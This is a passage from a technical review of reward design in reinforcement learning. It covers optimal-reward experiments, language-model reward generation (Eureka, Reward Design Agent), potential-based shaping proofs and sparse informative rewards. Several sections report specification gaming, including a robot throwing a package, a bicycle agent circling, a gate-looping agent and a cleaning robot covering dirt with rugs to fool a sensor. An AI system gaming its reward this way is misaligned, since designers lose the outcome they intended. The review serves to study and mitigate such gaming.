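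The rest comes from the top row. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is thirsty. A drink prevents about ten of these losses, worth roughly 0.4 before discounting, and the benefit begins immediately rather than after a walk to the food. The agent can therefore learn to drink before it has learned what drinking is for. The benefit is still smaller than the 0.5 it usually gets for eating, but if the thirst penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth as much as eight meals.

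The search results fit this account. Every reward that beat the hunger-only rewards penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for far more of their lives, but those agents did not eat often enough. An agent with unlimited time would not need the thirst penalty, because Q-learning eventually finds the best policy from the fitness reward alone, and that policy includes drinking.

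A second experiment makes a stronger case for rewarding something other than success. The food is now inside two boxes, and an agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes during the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as the food appeared. Agents trained on fitness alone could only start learning at that point, because until then their fitness was zero whatever they did.

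### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

If an unlimited agent needs no hints, the value of a teaching reward should depend on how limited the agent is. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent lived in a grid with three dead-end corridors and ate worms, which appeared at the end of one corridor at a time. The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible. Reaching a worm could require planning up to eight steps ahead, and an agent with a shorter planning limit often found no reward in any of its plans, so it moved at random.

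Sorg and colleagues added a second term to the reward, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The term is 0 for an action the agent has just repeated and close to 1 for one it has not tried in a long time, so it encourages a systematic search. They looked for the best weights for the two terms at each planning depth. At depth 0, the agent did not plan and the reward made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the plain reward for worms was as good as any. At the depths in between, the added term helped greatly, and in some cases an agent with the added term did at least as well as one that used the plain reward and planned two steps further.

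In a second test, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. With the plain reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than an agent moving at random, which ate one every 167. With the best weights, it ate one every 13. An agent that could keep track of where it had looked ate one every 9. The best weights were 0.147 for eating a worm and 0.989 for novelty. Someone who read this reward as a statement of the objective would conclude that the designer cared mainly about novelty.

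Sutton and Barto advised putting knowledge about how to reach the goal into the agent's initial value estimates and leaving the reward alone. Designers of planning agents do something similar by scoring each position where the look-ahead stops. Sorg et al. (2011), in *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, found that for many limited planners, every way of scoring these positions has a reward function that produces the same behaviour, but some reward functions produce behaviour that no scoring can. At least for these agents, keeping hints out of the reward therefore limits the behaviour a designer can produce.

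From the worm experiments, Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that special rewards have less opportunity to help as agents become less limited. A reward that suits a weak agent may therefore need replacing when the agent improves. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) improves the reward during the agent's lifetime, and Devidze adapts rewards to the learner's current policy.

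### Letting a language model write the reward

Trying every function in a small set works for four numbers, but not for a robot hand, where a reward can combine dozens of measurements in any formula. Earlier programs that searched for rewards adjusted the numbers in a template that a person supplied. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write the whole formula as code. It used GPT-4 and is now mostly of historical interest, but later systems have built on its method.

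The language model receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the states and actions. It writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one that runs. The system scores the trained agents with a success measure from the benchmark and keeps the reward function whose agent scored highest. It also summarizes that agent's training by listing the values of each reward term and the success measure at several points. The model receives the winning code and this summary, then writes 16 revised versions. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, producing up to 400 reward functions for each task.

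The summary matters because it shows the model which reward terms the agent managed to increase. When Ma and colleagues supplied only the success scores, performance on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6 per cent on average.

Eureka's developers tested it on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in the first benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the second, or 83 per cent overall. The abstract gives the same figure for tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" experts, so it seems to count ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a scale that compares each result with the human one. The training settings were those that worked well for the human rewards, so they did not favour Eureka.

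Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. A few correlated negatively but still taught the agent better than the human rewards did. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which measurements matter but are less skilled at combining them. In the tasks where they gave Eureka a human reward to start from, the resulting reward outperformed both the human reward and the one Eureka generated without it.

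### The package that the robot threw

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) object to guiding this search with success rates and similar signals, which "provide little semantic insight into the learned behavior". In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The success measure recorded only that the package had arrived, so it could not distinguish a throw from a push.

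The Reward Design Agent adds visual feedback on the robot's behavior. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each one. After the agents are trained, GPT-5 examines images from three attempts by each agent, scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done, and explains its scores. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then revises the list of subtasks if necessary and rewrites the reward code.

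In the package task, one early agent leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. The model attributed this to the reward for moving the box forward outweighing the reward for touching it. It therefore multiplied the forward reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing without both hands earned almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. They report the success rate and an alignment score between 0 and 1, based on GPT-4.1's ratings of how closely the robot followed the instruction in videos.

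| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark designers (dense) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only (sparse) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the designers' rewards on the humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues give 0.25 and 0.08 in their text, but their results for the individual tasks average to the figures in the table.)

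The bottom row is strong evidence for rewards designed to teach. With the same amount of training, agents rewarded only for success learned two of the 16 tasks and almost never succeeded at the other 14. The comparison does not include the other remedies Knox and colleagues proposed, such as starting from a policy that already works fairly well.

The comparison between the two automated systems is less clear. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka scored higher on success and the Reward Design Agent scored higher on alignment, which a model judged from videos. Each did better on the measure closer to the one that guided its search. No people rated the videos for alignment. On the basketball task, the Reward Design Agent got a perfect alignment score although its robot never scored a basket, so either the model's rating or the benchmark's success signal was wrong. Without that task, its average alignment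 on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, still above Eureka's 0.46.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since every candidate reward needs its own round of training. One humanoid task took between 240 and 360 hours of GPU time.

### Readable code with unexplained weights

Ma and colleagues call their rewards white-box code, and Lee and colleagues also describe generated reward code as interpretable. People can certainly read it. One of Eureka's published examples trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation. The final reward is 0.5 times a term for being close to that orientation, plus 0.3 times a term for having a fingertip near the object, minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

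Reading such code can expose mistakes. The first draft of this example added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so keeping the fingers away would have increased the reward. A later draft replaced the distance with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer.

But the code does not show why the weights should be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or why a constant in the first term rose from 20 to 30. The search kept these numbers because an agent trained with them scored well. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the success score provides "no useful information on why a reward function works or not". They also note that the same reward can perform very differently when the learning algorithm or its settings change, which is also true of hand-tuned rewards.

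The optimal-reward argument shows why this objection is serious. If a good reward compensates for a particular learner's weaknesses, any explanation of its weights has to mention those weaknesses, but the code describes only the robot and the object. Even the Hungry-Thirsty reward, which consists of four numbers, has this problem. Its bottom row gives twice as much to an agent that is thirsty after eating as to one that isn't. These cases are so rare that Singh and colleagues leave them out of their analysis of thirst, and the table alone doesn't show whether the difference helps the agent or is an accident of the search.

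The Reward Design Agent does somewhat better, because it records a reason for each revision. A reader can learn, for example, that the model tied forward motion to hand contact so that the robot would stop leaning on the box. The reasons more often explain why a term is included than why it has a particular weight. They are also a language model's guesses, and Lee and colleagues test whether the system as a whole improves behaviour, not whether each diagnosis is correct.

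### Where the objective is written down

Supporters of rewards designed to teach can reply that people who want to know the objective should read the success measure. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, it is the number of steps without hunger, and in most of Eureka's tasks, it is whether the robot did the job. Both are easier to understand than the rewards the searches found. A reward that teaches the wrong behaviour gets a low score, and the search discards it even if no one can explain what was wrong with it.

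This reply answers part of the complaint about the driving papers, most of which never separated the objective from the hints. Both camps agree that designers should write down a measure of outcomes, but they disagree about whether the agent should learn from it directly. The reply is convincing where the measure is complete and designers can test the finished agent in the conditions it will face, but both requirements are hard to meet.

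The thrown package shows what an incomplete success measure can miss. Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with a humanoid that learned to run. When a person described in words how its gait should change, Eureka produced a slightly slower robot that a large majority of 20 users preferred. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this as the normal case, in which a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly and the agent optimises an approximation. Separating the reward from the success measure moves this difficulty into the measure but doesn't remove it, and a search through hundreds of rewards is more likely to find a gap in the measure than a designer who tries a handful. Some open-ended tasks have no success measure, so a person or a model has to judge the behaviour and may make mistakes like the one in the basketball task.

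A success measure also gives no protection where nobody applies it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, warn that designers check a reward against the training scenarios they have in mind, and that the reward may lead to undesired behaviour elsewhere, such as on new terrain. An agent that keeps learning after release learns from the reward, whatever the success measure would have shown. In the box experiment, for example, the agents spent 10,000 steps opening boxes with nothing inside, which raised their fitness only because food came later. If food had never come, the same reward would have kept favouring open boxes while fitness stayed at zero.

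Finally, the search tests only the policies its agents learned, so it does not check that the best policy for the reward is also the best by the success measure. An agent that trains for longer or plans further ahead may find behaviour that earns more reward but does worse by the success measure. Designers can repeat the success test whenever the agent changes, or restrict the search to rewards that provably have the same best policies as the success measure.

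## Shaping terms that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. The approach rule in the corridor has the same fault.

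Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a short line of states. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right then earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the loop earns 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats the loop long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 points for every move to the left fixes this, because the loop then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

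### A score for every state

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule, the potential-based shaping that links the approach and retreat rules. The score of a state s, its potential Φ(s), is usually a guess at how promising the state is. With discounting, the shaping term for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

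The agent trains on the base reward plus F. Over a trajectory of N steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, as they did for the retreat rule. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true in a task that never ends, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every policy's return changes by that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

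Klassen's slides also give the proof in terms of single choices. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, b)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the actions b available there. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

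Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. A version of this identity holds for every policy, so a policy that falls 5 points short of the best still falls 5 points short after shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

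In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, each step forward then earns +1 of shaping reward and each step back earns −1, so a step back followed by a step forward adds zero. The time rule gives −1 per step, so the combined reward is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back.

| | Time rule | Shaping | Combined return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | −4 | +4 | 0 |
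| Dawdler | −6 | +4 | −2 |

Both agents gain 4 points from shaping because they started at a distance of 4 from the goal, so the slower agent is still 2 points behind. An agent that paces forever gains at most a few points from shaping but loses a point per step, so it still does worst.

### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also call the potential-based form necessary, meaning that any other kind of shaping term may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They do not claim that every such term does harm. Parr (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Shaping* that for any shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

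In the corridor, suppose the designer keeps the time rule and adds a bonus of 1.5 for each step forward, but no extra penalty for stepping back. Forward steps now earn 0.5 and backward steps −1, so a detour still loses half a point and the direct route is still best. But if a slide leads from the last cell before the goal back to the start, each loop of three forward steps and one slide earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and an agent that loops forever outscores every agent that reaches the goal. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted 3 points for the slide, so the loop would have gained nothing from the shaping.

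Ng and colleagues proved this converse under an assumption about which transitions the environment allows, and *Reward Shaping* credits Jenner and co-authors with a version that needs weaker assumptions. For a single known task, more changes to the reward are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* characterises the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in each task. Designing or checking a reward that relies on this larger set requires knowing how the environment works. But a reader can confirm from the formula alone that a potential-based hint is safe, even if they don't understand the potential.

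Knox and colleagues closely examined driving papers that used shaping terms, and none addressed whether those terms had changed the best policy. This casts doubt on what Parr tells his students, that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper.

### Where an episode stops

The cancellation leaves one term that the agent can influence, the potential of the state where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent one step from both, in a state with zero potential, receives a shaped reward of 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the first ending, despite its original reward of 0, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

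Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, which makes the two endings worth 0 and 100 again. The rule also covers episodes that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, since the agent's actions determine where it is when time runs out. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

Failing to set the terminal potential to zero also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the task. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding c to each reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). To preserve the best policy, the final step would have to add c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which equals the discounted total of receiving c at every step forever.

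Designers also break the guarantee when they leave the discount factor out of the shaping formula, which Parr says sometimes happens in practice. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a step forward would then add 1 to the return, and the step back would subtract only 0.9 because it comes one step later, so the agent gains 0.1 from the loop. That may be too small to matter in a particular task, but the theorem no longer applies.

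Tasks without discounting need a further condition. In Klassen's slides, the condition is that every policy eventually reaches the end, which is false in the corridor. Grześ's conditions hold there, because the goal can always be reached and every step before it has a negative reward.

### The same hint as a starting estimate

Sutton and Barto wanted designers to put hints into the agent's initial value estimates instead of the reward. For a common class of learning algorithms, this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the base reward but starts with each estimate higher than the first agent's by Φ(s).

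Wiewiora shows by induction that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount, so the second agent's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) above the first agent's. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it cannot affect an agent that chooses actions by comparing their estimates. Most standard methods choose this way, including those that always take the action with the highest estimate and those that occasionally take a random one instead. The two agents therefore behave identically throughout training, apart from chance.

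In the corridor, the designer could start each cell's estimates at minus its distance to the goal and train on the plain time rule. The agent would learn as fast as with shaping, and anyone reading its reward would see −1 per step. Wiewiora recommends this for tasks with a limited number of separate states. At least for this kind of hint and agent, this approach removes much of the disagreement between people who want a clean reward and those who want faster learning.

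Müller and Kudenko describe adjusting the initial estimates as challenging and sometimes undesirable in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network stores the estimates, so shaping rewards are still useful there. Wiewiora's proof also assumes that each update changes one entry in a table, whereas an update to a network changes its estimates for many states at once. The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory however the agent stores its estimates. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of the policies a network can represent, even if the best policy is not among them. It may still change which of those policies training finds.

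### A safe hint can be a poor teacher

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a finite training run may end before the agent finds that policy. Müller and Kudenko illustrate this with the most informative potential possible, the return that an ideal agent would get from each state. With this potential, every optimal action has a value of zero after shaping, and every other action has a negative value. They used it to train agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one.

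The outcome depended on the agent's initial estimates. With all of them at 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. With estimates at zero, it learned quickly but took longer to become reliable, and starting them just 0.01 away from zero solved that problem. If the estimates begin too high, every action at first turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all. A mediocre action can look like an improvement when the estimates begin too low, and the agent keeps repeating it.

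Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential by a constant in all states except those that end an episode, which has a similar effect to changing the initial value estimates. The shift preserves the best policy, but it can put a large shaping reward on the final step. Early in training, the agent then rushes to any ending if that reward is positive, or avoids all endings, including the goal, if it is negative.

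A mistaken potential can also slow learning. Suppose the goal is moved to the left end of the corridor and the agent starts at the right end, but the potential still increases to the right. Each step towards the new goal now earns −2, except the last, while pushing against the right-hand wall earns −1. The direct route takes three steps at −2 and a final step at +2, because the potential returns from −3 to zero when the episode ends. Its total is −4, while an agent that stays at the wall loses a point per step indefinitely, so the correct route is still best. Staying at the wall was best under the earlier rule that penalised only steps not towards the old goal.

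By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent starts with its highest value estimates on the cells furthest from the goal, and it has to learn to correct them. Wiewiora warns that when initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Parr says that a terrible potential can waste a lot of exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy does not change.

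*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot learned to walk only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping, which adds the score itself to the reward at every step instead of the change in the score. However, the potential-based terms tolerated changes in their weights better. The theorem gives one reason to expect this, since a potential multiplied by any number is still a potential. By contrast, the bonus for forward steps in the plain corridor leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if it is below 2 points.

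### Fading the hint out

A designer can also withdraw the shaping as the agent improves. *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The shaping term becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the subscript marks when the agent visits each state. The sum still cancels as long as the value subtracted for a state equals the value added for it one step earlier. A designer can therefore shrink the potential to zero during training without changing the objective, so that the agent finishes on the base reward alone. Müller and Kudenko note that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a choice of initial estimates.

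Potential-based shaping cannot express the temporary leniency about collisions that Knox and colleagues proposed for driving. A crash and a safe arrival both end the episode, so both have a potential of zero, and from the same state both receive the same shaping reward, −Φ(s), which leaves the gap between their rewards unchanged. The lenient term therefore changes the objective for as long as it lasts, and designers who use it have to make sure that it disappears and that the agent then trains long enough on the full penalty.

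### Reading the combined reward

The guarantee leaves the best policy unchanged, but someone who sees only the final rewards can still misread the objective. Take a corridor of a hundred cells with the time rule, γ = 0.9 and the potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. For an agent 50 steps from the goal, a step forward earns −1 + 0.9 × (−49) + 50 = 4.9, and a step back earns −1 + 0.9 × (−51) + 50 = 3.1. Because both rewards are positive, a reader would reasonably conclude that the designer wants the agent to wander, although the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal.

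Because of discounting, a continuous negative potential always gives positive shaping to some small moves in the wrong direction, as Müller and Kudenko show. A positive potential gives negative shaping to small amounts of progress. At γ = 0.99, for example, an agent that raises its potential from 50 to 50.4 receives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The sign of a single shaped reward is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the designer approves of the step.

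The shaped reward is dense even when the base reward is sparse, so it scores badly on the count of nonzero entries that Devidze and colleagues used. Designers can easily make the shaped reward clearer to readers by publishing the base reward and the potential as separate functions, along with the discount factor and the treatment of terminal states. Readers can then take the objective from the base reward and check that the shaping has the right form. If only the combined reward is available, they have to infer the potential from it, as researchers sometimes try to do with learned rewards.

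The potential can be readable too. In one of Ng and colleagues' grids, a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. In another grid, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they estimated the remaining time from the number of flags already collected. A reader can understand these estimates and judge whether they are plausible.

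Publishing the potential separately also lets readers recover the base return from the shaped return. The shaped return equals the base return minus the potential of the starting state, so they can add that potential back. In the five-cell corridor without discounting, the shaped return is the negative of the number of wasted steps, which gives 0 for the direct agent and −2 for the dawdler.

### Safe shaping on top of the wrong reward

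Potential-based shaping preserves the best behaviour under the base reward, even when that reward is wrong. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. A cleaning robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that do not look dirty, so a covered cell counts as much as a clean one.

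Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts and found that their sensor scores were nearly equal. One policy covered all the dirt and got the maximum score of 24, but made no deliveries. The other carried dirt to the bin and got 23.9, with an average of 3.6 deliveries.

Osei then trained an agent on changes in the sensor's count, plus potential-based shaping that guided it towards the nearest dirt or, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes the agent had a sensor score of 23 and delivered nothing. The shaping made the trip to the bin easier to find, but it could not make a delivery worth more than a rug. Osei doesn't mention setting the potential to zero at the 40-step limit, as Grześ requires. But with γ = 0.95, discounting would have shrunk any leftover potential to about an eighth of its size, so it is unlikely to explain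 the result.

A second agent also lost 2 points for every rug it used and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. It used no rugs and delivered two of the four units, and its sensor score was the same, 23. This penalty is a correction to the base reward, not a shaping term. Osei proves that in this grid the rise in the sensor's count always equals the total number of deliveries, rugs used and undelivered loads. Subtracting one point for each rug or undelivered load would therefore make the return equal the number of deliveries.

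The proof is more convincing than the experiment. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout, and the published tallies contain inconsistencies. The first agent's sensor score implies that three cells stopped looking dirty, but the tally counts two. Osei says the second agent abandoned no dirt, but its tally includes one unit it picked up and never delivered. The second agent also had 300 more episodes of training and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the first agent's even though the penalty was still in place.

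## What a readable reward costs in learning speed

Potential-based shaping can greatly speed up learning without changing the best behaviour, but it usually puts a nonzero reward on almost every state. Devidze and colleagues studied how much of that speedup a designer can keep while rewarding only a handful of states. They treat sparse rewards as easier to interpret, so their experiments roughly measure how many extra training episodes a readable reward requires.

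### How far ahead the agent has to look

In their account, a reward is informative if an agent can tell good actions from bad ones without looking far ahead. To measure this, they take a policy π that is optimal for the base reward and add up only the first few rewards that follow an action:

Q_h(s, a) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰr_h

Here the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The h-step optimality gap is the lead that π's own action has over a when one counts only these rewards:

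δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

In the five-cell corridor with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, walking straight from the start to the goal has a return of 0.729. Pushing against the left-hand wall once and then walking has a return of 0.656, so the full gap is 0.073. But the first three rewards are zero in both cases, so an agent that looks only three steps ahead has no reason to go right. Potential-based shaping, with the best possible return from each cell as the potential, gives the wasted step an immediate reward of −0.073 and every other step on both paths a reward of zero. The gap is then 0.073 at every horizon.

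The informativeness score penalises a reward wherever its short-term gap is smaller than the full gap under the base reward:

I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

where δ* is that full gap, and the sum covers every state, every suboptimal action and a list of horizons that the designer picks. The best possible score is zero, which shaping with the optimal returns achieves.

### Choosing which states to reward

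Devidze and colleagues look for the highest-scoring reward function that is nonzero only at the goal and in at most B other states, with no single reward exceeding a fixed size. The function must also meet an invariance condition. In every state, π must outperform each suboptimal action by at least the smallest gap between optimal and suboptimal actions in that state under the base reward.

Any policy that is best for the new reward must also be best for the base reward, but the reverse need not hold. If two routes to the goal are equally short, the new reward may favour one of them, whereas potential-based shaping would keep them tied. This looser condition allows sparser rewards.

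Once the designer has chosen which states to reward, finding the best values is a standard problem that existing solvers handle well. The problem always has a solution, because the base reward meets all the conditions. Choosing the states is harder, since a grid with 48 cells besides the goal has about 1.7 million possible sets of five.

The algorithm therefore adds one state at a time. It starts with the goal alone, tries adding each other state, solves for the best values in each case, and keeps the state that raises the score most. It repeats this from the enlarged set until it has used up the budget. For five states in this grid, it solves 230 problems.

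A greedy search can miss good combinations, such as two states that help only when both carry a reward. Devidze and colleagues prove that their greedy search achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible improvement. The constant c depends on the task and is at most 1, so the guaranteed fraction is at most about 63 per cent and may be much lower. The proof adds a penalty for large rewards to the score and makes several assumptions about the score's shape.

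### Eight rewards for one grid

The main experiment uses a seven-by-seven grid of four rooms connected by gates. The agent can move in four directions, and one move in ten goes in a random other direction. The base reward is 10 for moving right from the top-right corner, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.95 and episodes last at most 50 steps. Devidze and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on each reward, averaged the results over 40 runs, and always measured performance by the base reward.

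They also built a reward by hand. They ranked the cells by importance, with the goal first, then the four gates, then the centres of the rooms. They took the top five cells after the goal. In each of these cells, one optimal action earned +1 and every other action earned −1.

Devidze's thesis lists how many episodes the agents needed to reach a given share of the full expected return. The counts of rewarded states below include the goal, and the informativeness scores are averages of a close variant of the sum above.

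| Reward | Rewarded states | Informativeness | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| Same subgoals, optimised values | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Three states chosen by the algorithm | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Five states chosen by the algorithm | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
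| All states, optimised values | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential from the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Potential from the optimal returns | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

With the base reward, agents needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95 per cent. Rewarding three chosen states cut this to 1,514 episodes, and rewarding five cut it to 822, which is 25 times faster than the base reward. When the same method could reward all 49 states, agents needed 90 episodes. Keeping the reward sparse therefore made learning about nine times slower in this grid, although the first few states brought most of the benefit.

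The 15 episodes in the last row are a less useful comparison because, with that potential, the best action in each state also has the highest immediate reward, so the agent hardly has to plan. Devidze and colleagues say this makes learning trivial.

Learning speed depends heavily on which states carry the rewards. With optimised values on the hand-picked cells, agents needed 14,252 episodes to reach 95 per cent, 17 times as many as with the five cells the algorithm chose. This is surprising, because Devidze reports that the algorithm also picked gates. In the thesis figures, agents reached 25 per cent sooner with the hand-picked cells than with three states chosen by the algorithm, but with the three chosen states they needed less than a ninth as many episodes to reach 95 per cent. The 2021 paper nevertheless calls these two rewards comparable.

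The informativeness score predicts these results fairly well. Among the seven rewards that preserve the best behaviour, it misorders only one pair by time to reach 95 per cent. The five-state reward scores higher than the potential from the hand-made reward but took over five times as long. Two other rewards both score zero, although one needed 15 episodes and the other 90. Devidze repeated the grid experiment with six versions of the score and, separately, with three lists of horizons, and found the designed rewards effective in every case.

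### Why the hand-made subgoals taught the wrong behaviour

Agents trained on the hand-made reward never reached 75 per cent of the return. Devidze and colleagues attribute this to the kind of fault that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. A short calculation shows how that fault could arise here.

If we ignore the random moves and the step limit, an agent that continues from the first gate to the goal earns 1 for this gate, 0.81 for the next one and 6.3 for the goal after discounting, or about 8.1 in total. The total rises to about 9 if the fifth rewarded cell is on the route. If the agent instead steps back and forth through the gate forever, it earns 1 on every second step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, after discounting. The penalties for wrong actions don't prevent this, because the agent always takes the right action at the gate and turns back in the next cell,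 where mistakes carry no penalty.

The invariance condition rules out such a reward because it requires going on from that next cell to be better than going back. If this gate were the only rewarded cell besides the goal, any bonus above about 0.68 would make the loop worthwhile, and the required margin lowers the limit further. The solver can set a smaller bonus or penalise wrong moves instead. A person placing +1 and −1 by intuition cannot easily see where the limit is.

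The same faulty reward worked well as a basis for potential-based shaping. When Devidze and colleagues calculated the best returns under it and used them as a potential, agents learned the task in 146 episodes. The shaping removed the incentive to loop but kept the information that gates are good places to be. The drawback was a reward on all 49 states.

### The key and the goal

In the second task, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to a goal beyond 0.9. The position can be any number in that range, so the method can't consider every state separately. Devidze and colleagues divided the line into 20 segments and counted each one twice, with and without the key, which gives 40 coarse states. They designed a reward for the coarse version and applied it to every position within a segment.

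Agents trained on the base reward failed to learn the task, but those trained on a reward with a budget of five coarse states or on denser designed rewards learned it. The results appear only as learning curves, so there is no figure for how much sparseness slows learning to compare with the one from the grid.

One entry in the five-state reward gives a large bonus for the "pick" action where the key lies. Anyone who knows the task can see why the bonus is there. The agent can pick up the key only once, so the bonus doesn't create a loop like the one at the gate.

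The guarantee is weaker in this setting, where it holds approximately if positions in the same segment behave almost alike. Devidze warns that it may fail when the agent's policy is a neural network, although such agents also learned from the designed rewards, but slightly less well.

### Rewards that change with the learner

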